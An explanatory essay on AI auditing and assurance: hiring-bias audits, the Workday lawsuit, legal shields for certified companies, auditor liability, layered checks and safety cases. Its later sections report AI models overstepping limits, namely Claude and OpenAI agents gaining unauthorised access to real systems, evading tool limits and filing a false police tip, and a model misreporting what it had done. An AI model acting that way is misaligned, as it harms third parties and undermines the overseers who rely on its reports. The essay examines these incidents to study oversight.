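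Whether an audit shows compliance can depend on which stage of hiring it measures. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees who wanted to become supervisors had to pass a written test, and Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court ruled that the overall result was no defence against claims by Black candidates whom the test had eliminated. An employer with a perfect impact ratio for final job offers could lose in the same way if its software rejected too many women at the start.

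Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a vendor's audit combines two employers. At the larger one, the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. At the smaller one, it selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.95, but the ratio at the smaller employer is 0.5, and the gap there is statistically significant. A woman rejected by the smaller employer could cite the 0.5 ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim, even if the audit reported only the pooled figure.

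An audit may also not cover the trait in dispute. New York's Local Law 144 does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, both of which are at issue in the best-known American lawsuit over AI in hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and alleges that he was rejected every time, according to a 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability and that Workday was liable as the employers' "agent". In July 2024 the court let the claims go ahead (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). If the agent theory succeeds, vendors could be directly liable for their tools, and an employer's audit might do little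 to protect them.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. This step required only a low standard of proof (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs have since asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of much larger groups.

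Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and also asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the disputed features came from two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, no single audit of Workday's software could show how it treated applicants at every employer.

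Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is fairly weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates would be much more useful. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' evidence is also limited, because their expert had no age data to analyse. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

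### A certified product that breaks three other laws

An AI standard also leaves questions open under laws other than discrimination law. Suppose a company sells a camera that watches a swimming pool and sounds an alarm if a child falls in. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its own target is to detect 95% of falls, its tests show 97%, and the auditor finds all the records in order.

The company also keeps video of its customers' children to train its next model, without telling the families or having any legal basis. In Europe, this would break data protection law. It advertises that the camera "never misses a fall", which its own tests disprove, so it has misled consumers. The company had hardly tested the camera at dusk, and one evening at dusk it fails and a child is badly hurt. A court in a product liability case would ask whether the camera was as safe as people were entitled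 to expect, and meeting a target that the company set for itself does not settle that.

Nobody had asked the auditor for an opinion on the company's advertisements or its liability. Colorado's new act expressly preserves consumer protection and product liability claims, so a company there could not escape them by complying with the act.

### The case for protecting audited companies

Without legal protection, a company may have good reasons to avoid an audit. A favourable report might not help it much in court, and an unfavourable one could become the other side's best evidence, so a cautious lawyer may advise against having an audit done. Protection would give the company a reason to pay for one.

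Similar legal protection already exists in other fields. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The company has to show that its programme conformed, so a court can still examine the programme itself, whereas under SB 813's first draft the certificate alone would have ended the case.

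A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813, arguing that independent experts could adapt standards faster than government agencies and that legal clarity would help people trust AI. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, partly because it kept industry out of the certifying bodies. A legal shield may therefore attract fewer companies than its supporters hope if companies dislike the audit that comes with it.

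### The case against, and "audit-washing"

The committee's main objection was that immunity removes the reason to be careful. It imagined a company that puts certified driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March draft, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. A company might even avoid investigating its own product, so that nobody could show it had acted intentionally.

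Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $50 million judgment, an expected cost of $1 million a year. A $200,000 repair would halve the risk.

| Effect of the certificate | What the certificate saves the developer | What the repair then saves it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 |
| Presumption that defeats half of valid claims | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Full defence | $1 million | $0 |

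With a full defence, the certificate would be worth buying, but the developer would have no financial reason to make the repair unless the certifier insisted on it. The certificate and the repair would both still be worth paying for under the presumption. However, the numbers are invented, and the repair would also be a bad investment if the presumption defeated 90% of valid claims.

Certifiers would compete for clients, so they would be tempted to demand less of them. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, named itself as one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier. Under the bill, the worst penalty for a certifier that approved a dangerous product would have been losing its designation.

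Critics use "audit-washing" to describe a weak or narrow audit that makes a company look accountable without making it so. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu gave an early warning about this in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Today such an audit mostly improves the company's reputation. If passing it were a full defence against liability, it would also take away an injured person's right to compensation, even though that person had no say in choosing the auditor.

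The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies, argued that no special protection is needed because courts can already consider whether a defendant met good standards. The group has an obvious interest in this position, but its argument is persuasive while AI standards are so immature. Connecticut's approach lets companies benefit from a good audit without forcing courts to accept a bad one. A presumption would make more sense once there is evidence that certified systems cause less harm. Connecticut may gather such evidence, since its law also sets up a pilot in which up to five approved bodies would verify compliance with state AI and privacy laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

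### What auditors owe to people who rely on them

An auditor who does careless work can be liable to the client for breach of contract. Other people who rely on the report usually find it harder to sue successfully. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court ruled that the lender could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence, though it could sue for fraud. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts now also allow negligence claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would receive the report, such as a named bank.

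On this approach, an employer might have a claim if the auditor knew the report was meant for that employer. A rejected applicant, who is one of thousands and has probably never seen the report, would have a much weaker claim.

Courts are often more willing to help people who are physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, because it had let its seal be used to persuade people to buy them. A certifier whose mark appears on the pool camera could face a similar claim. Such claims are uncertain, however, and national courts disagreed about whether the certifier in the PIP breast implant cases was liable to patients.

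Liability gives auditors a reason to be thorough, but too much could leave nobody willing to do audits. Suppose an auditor charges $300,000, and there is a 1% chance that a careless mistake leads to a $100 million judgment. The expected cost is $1 million, more than three times the fee. If the law capped damages at $3 million, the expected cost would fall to $30,000, which the auditor could afford. Spending $10,000 on extra testing that halved the chance of a mistake would still be worthwhile, because it would cut the expected cost by $15,000. With a $1 million cap, the same testing would save only $5,000, and the auditor would probably skip it.

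Germany caps financial auditors' liability for ordinary negligence in compulsory audits. The cap is €16 million when the audited company is listed. A cap for AI auditors would need an exception for deliberate or reckless misconduct. Otherwise, an auditor could treat a false report as a business expense with a known maximum.

Auditors can also protect themselves by narrowing the audit's scope, offering limited instead of reasonable assurance, or giving no opinion on the hardest questions, as several auditors of online platforms did. Heavier liability could therefore produce more careful audits that cover less. A law that raises auditors' liability would also have to set the audit's minimum scope and its level of assurance.

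## Combining layers of assurance across an AI system's life

An audit with a narrow scope can still be useful if other checks cover what it leaves out. Engineers call this defence in depth. They place several safeguards in sequence and expect each to catch some of the faults the earlier ones missed. AI developers have adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for public release.

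Every assurance technique misses some faults, so a company needs more than one even for a single assessment. It also needs to test an AI system at more than one stage, because faults enter at different times. A test before launch cannot find a fault that an update introduces six months later. If the company waits until after launch to test a hiring system, it may discover a design mistake only after it has spent its budget and some applicants have missed out on jobs.

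### From design to retirement

The hiring company could arrange its checks like this:

| Stage | A fault that can enter | Main check | Who does it | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The model rewards similarity to past employees | Impact assessment | Company staff, with recruiters, applicants and an outside reviewer | A new purpose or type of job |
| Data | The files contain no scanned résumés | Comparison with applications that employers really receive | Data staff, then an auditor with a separate sample | A new country, language or source of data |
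| Training | The model prefers résumés it wrote itself | Performance tests, bias tests and red teaming | The language model's developer, then testers at the company | Retraining or a new language model |
| Release | Managers ignore a bad result | Review of the evidence and the decision | An outside assessor and a senior manager with no sales target | A new version or weaker safeguards |
| Use | Employers rely on the ranking more than planned | Monitoring, complaints and regular audits | The company, employers and regulators | An incident, an alert or a change in who applies |
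| Retirement | An old version keeps ranking people | Check of connections and records | The company and each employer | A late complaint, or signs that the old version is still running |

Later checks often reuse material from earlier ones. If nobody notices at the data stage that the company's résumés are all typed, the performance test, the bias audit and the release review will probably all use the same files and miss the same fault. Someone who asked three employers for a week's applications could find the fault in an afternoon.

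The company also depends on the developer of the language model it rents. If the developer replaces that model without telling its customers, nobody at the company will know to repeat the tests.

Retirement is the easiest stage to forget. Suppose the company moves its customers to a new ranking model, but one employer's software keeps sending résumés to the old one, which nobody monitors any more. The company should confirm that the old version has stopped receiving applications. It must also decide which records to keep. A rejected applicant may sue a year later, and what happened would be very hard to establish without the old model and its logs. Data protection law limits how long the company can keep personal data, so it also needs to set a date for deleting the records.

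### What three checks miss together

Three independent checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Independent means that a fault that gets past one check is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next.

Now suppose that all three assessors rely on the developer's own records, and that 10% of faults leave no trace there. None of the assessors can find those faults, however careful they are. If each check still misses 20% of all faults, it must miss a share *m* of the other 90%, where

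0.1 + 0.9 × *m* = 0.2

This makes *m* one-ninth, or about 11%. The share of all faults that the three checks miss together is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10.1%. That is nearly 13 times the first figure, although each check is exactly as good as before when judged alone.

| Number of checks | Faults missed if the checks are independent | Faults missed if 10% are invisible to all of them |
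|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help, but a much cruder one could help a great deal if it did not use the developer's records. If it missed half of all faults, whether or not they left a trace in the records, it would cut the share of faults missed by every check from 10.1% to 5.1%. For the hiring tool, such a check might involve submitting a few hundred scanned résumés from outside the company.

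Separate teams can share blind spots even when they never talk. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Most of the programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same test far more often than chance would explain. AI assessors who use the same benchmarks, or the same AI model to read transcripts, could easily share blind spots too.

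Layers of assurance therefore help only to the extent that they fail in different ways. A company choosing another check should ask where the assessor's evidence will come from before asking how thorough the assessor is.

### Auditing the developer, the model and the product

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes three connected audits. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the language model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. It covers at least performance, truthfulness, robustness and how easily someone could extract the training data. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model has a lawful purpose, whether the model suits that purpose, and how the product affects people before and after launch.

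The results of each audit inform the others. In the hiring case, a model auditor might find that the language model misreads scanned pages and record this as a limitation. The application auditor would read this and test the ranking tool on scanned résumés. Logs from real use would go back to the developer, and the governance auditor would check that the developer had a way to receive and act on such reports.

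No single audit could do all this. A model auditor can find biased training data but cannot tell whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully, because that depends on the setting and the country. An application auditor may never see the training data. The three audits also require different skills and access, so Mökander and colleagues would let different organisations do them.

They describe the audits as jointly sufficient to identify the risks of language models, which seems too strong. They also admit that measures of qualities such as truthfulness are often poor, and that nobody can deal with every risk by examining the technology. The design is a blueprint that does not specify who should do the audits.

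It could also create a shared blind spot like the one in the calculation above. Mökander and colleagues want auditors and developers to work together at every level, and the governance and model auditors would depend heavily on what the developer gave them. Application auditors depend on the developer less, because they can often work with only a product's inputs and outputs. Yet Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every developer and use application audits more selectively.

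### A framework tried on two systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to assess a single system from the first decision to build it through to monitoring in use, but not its retirement. A chart shows how much responsibility leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects have at each stage. The assessor interviews people from these groups, collects data, code and documents, and then rates both the process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system also receives one of four grades, one of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge it.

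The researchers tried the framework at two organisations, each with more than 1,000 employees. At a private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents. Managers had pushed for it largely to show that the company was doing something with AI, although they had little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designers had not properly consulted the intended users, who received it badly, and the company never deployed it. An assessor at the design stage might have prevented much of this waste.

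Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool that helps allocate housing assistance. One user wanted to know how the model affected people in practice but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some interviewees had trouble answering questions about earlier stages. The researchers conclude that an organisation with limited resources may gain most from early assurance, when mistakes are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

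Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the framework. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. However, one called it too high-level, and others thought assessors might apply it inconsistently.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. In both trials, the researchers relied on interviews and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they hardly tested the part of the framework that rates results. They also interviewed nobody seeking housing. They found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues say that only long-term studies could establish whether the framework improves AI systems.

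### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines separate reports into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even good reports do not establish this conclusion by themselves. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

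The hiring company's main claim might be that its model is acceptable for ranking applicants for office jobs. That claim depends on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | When the claim lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model puts fewer than 1% of well-qualified applicants near the bottom | A test on 3,000 real applications | Future applications resemble the test set | Employers start to use it in a new country or for other jobs |
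| Men and women have similar chances of reaching a recruiter | A bias audit of the top 20 names | Recruiters keep reading 20 names | An employer changes the cutoff |
| Recruiters correct serious mistakes | Records of applicants they moved up | Recruiters look below the top 20 | Already, because they rarely do |
| The company notices new faults within a week | A trial with deliberate errors | Alerts reach someone who can suspend the model | That person leaves, or the software changes |

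The third row shows why the argument is worth writing down. A performance tester might accept a few bad rankings because recruiters will correct them, while the employer tells recruiters to trust the ranking because someone has tested it. The mistakes could then go uncorrected because each layer relies on the other to deal with them.

techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, an opinion piece by the consultancy Synoptix, recommends arguments of this kind, with a clear link from detailed evidence to broad claims. It also describes how teams can miss risks that cross their boundaries. For example, a security breach might introduce bias, but the security team may not test for bias and the fairness team may not hear about the breach. For Synoptix, a key question is when an assessor has done enough to be confident. A safety case helps with this by showing which claims still lack evidence,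 but it cannot reveal a risk that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic has published documents close to safety cases. One is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR and some of Anthropic's own staff reviewed. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to assess a new model, and corrected it three days later. One correction made clear that red teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers could have relied much too heavily on the original wording, and Anthropic could correct it because the claim was written down.

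As with METR's reviews, people who start from the company's own argument may miss what it left out. To counter this, a separate team could write the best argument against release before the reviewers read the company's version.

### When a finding should expire

If there is a 2% chance each week that some change makes a test result out of date, the chance that the result still holds after 26 weeks is 0.98²⁶, or about 59%. After a year it is about 35%. A finding about something that changes more slowly, such as how a board makes decisions, might have a 0.2% chance of becoming outdated each week, and would still have about a 90% chance of holding after a year. A yearly audit therefore makes more sense for management than for a model that changes every few weeks.

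Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend different timetables. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, while software would continuously monitor things that change fast, such as a system's settings. Each finding would come with its assumptions and would lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true.

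The conditions for cancelling an audit should not include every small update, because a product that changed weekly would then almost never have a valid audit, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings. The hiring company could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after each update and keep the finding if the results stayed close to those of the version the auditor examined. A company also has a reason to call a major change minor, so it should not decide alone whether its own audit has expired. The auditor should write the conditions in advance and receive the monitoring alerts directly.

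### OpenAI's unreleased model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests, it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

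Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is a good example of a release-stage check working, at a real commercial cost. The timing mattered because one of the faults could have weakened later checks. A user who relies on an agent's own account of its work will struggle to notice unauthorised actions if the agent misreports them.

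The case is weaker evidence of how reliable such tests usually are. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard for passing and made the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how many faults the same process missed in models that passed. The company also had unusual reasons to be strict. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

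### Claude's actions on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, so preparing evidence for an outside review exposed a gap in the internal one.

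All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the real internet. Claude was also running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in these tests. The instructions, the network barrier and the decision to remove the safeguards all depended on the belief that the test environment was sealed, so every layer failed at once when that belief turned out to be wrong.

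Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work, so the review wasn't realistic without AI. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But a model may fail to recognise a mistake in a transcript for the same reason it made the mistake, so a second review by another company's model would be useful.

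The incidents also led Anthropic to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and to briefly pause its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

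*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the actions was an invented police tip. A single false tip may do little harm, but small mistakes add up if nobody notices them. A fault that wrongly rejects 50 applicants a day will affect 3,000 people in 60 days.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). But users give unclear instructions every day, so the company says it also relies on other layers, including training and classifiers (programs that screen for unwanted behaviour).

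### How extra checks can do harm

Claude's four break-ins happened during tests that were meant to measure a danger safely. Other industries have had similar accidents. In 1966, metal plates installed as a safety feature at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, explains in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) how extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe, for example by introducing new ways to fail. If each auditor given a copy of a model's weights has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, giving copies to five auditors creates a 4.9% chance per year of at least one leak (1 − 0.99⁵). Having auditors work on the developer's premises would reduce this risk.

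Sagan also describes shirking, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. This can leave several layers of assurance with little actual checking, as happened with an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, had not read BAE's reports.

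Shirking alone would have to be severe to make three checks worse than one. If one careful check misses 20% of faults, three independent checks would do worse together only if each missed more than about 58%. But the Nimrod case shows that severe shirking happens. A company can reduce it by naming one person who must answer for each risk, as Kim and colleagues' chart of responsibilities encourages, and by sometimes planting a known fault to see who reports it.

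Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected. A developer that believes its checks miss 0.8% of faults might release a model it would have held back if it had known the figure was 10.1%. This is a strong argument against treating layers as independent, but a weaker one for going back to a single check, which would miss 20% in the same example.

### Cost and small companies

Each extra check also finds fewer faults for the money. Suppose a system has 100 faults, 10 of which no ordinary check can find, and every check costs $100,000. The first check finds 80 faults, at $1,250 each. The third finds about one, for roughly $100,000. A fourth of the same kind would cost over $900,000 per fault on average. The cruder check that doesn't use the developer's records would instead find about five, at around $20,000 each. A company with a limited budget should therefore usually buy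 a different check before another similar one.

Few companies may want to pay for even one outside check. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams knew the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues agree that organisations currently lack the incentives to do so.

The burden is heaviest for small companies. A $60,000 assurance programme costs three cents per applicant for a company that ranks two million people a year, but $30 per applicant for one that ranks 2,000. Companies that rent the same language model could share the work of auditing it. Split among 500 companies, a $1 million audit costs each of them $2,000, and each then has to test only what it adds to the model. A regulator could also publish a common set of test résumés, though developers might train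 their models on it.

Checks can be proportionate to risk, which is the best reply to the cost objection. A company that uses AI to suggest titles for job advertisements may need only a short impact assessment and a way to report mistakes, while one that uses it to rank applicants needs fresh test data, an outside bias audit and monitoring. Kim and colleagues' interviewees suggested concentrating on high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they did not work on, and perhaps replacing some interviews with emails.

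Risk does not always depend on a company's size, however. A start-up with five employees could sell software that helps doctors to diagnose cancer, and the patients would need as much protection as if a large firm had sold it. Publicly funding the start-up's checks would be better than exempting it. New York's experience also suggests that companies should not decide unsupervised which systems are high-risk. A regulator could base the required checks on easily verified facts, such as what a tool is used to decide and how many people it ranks.
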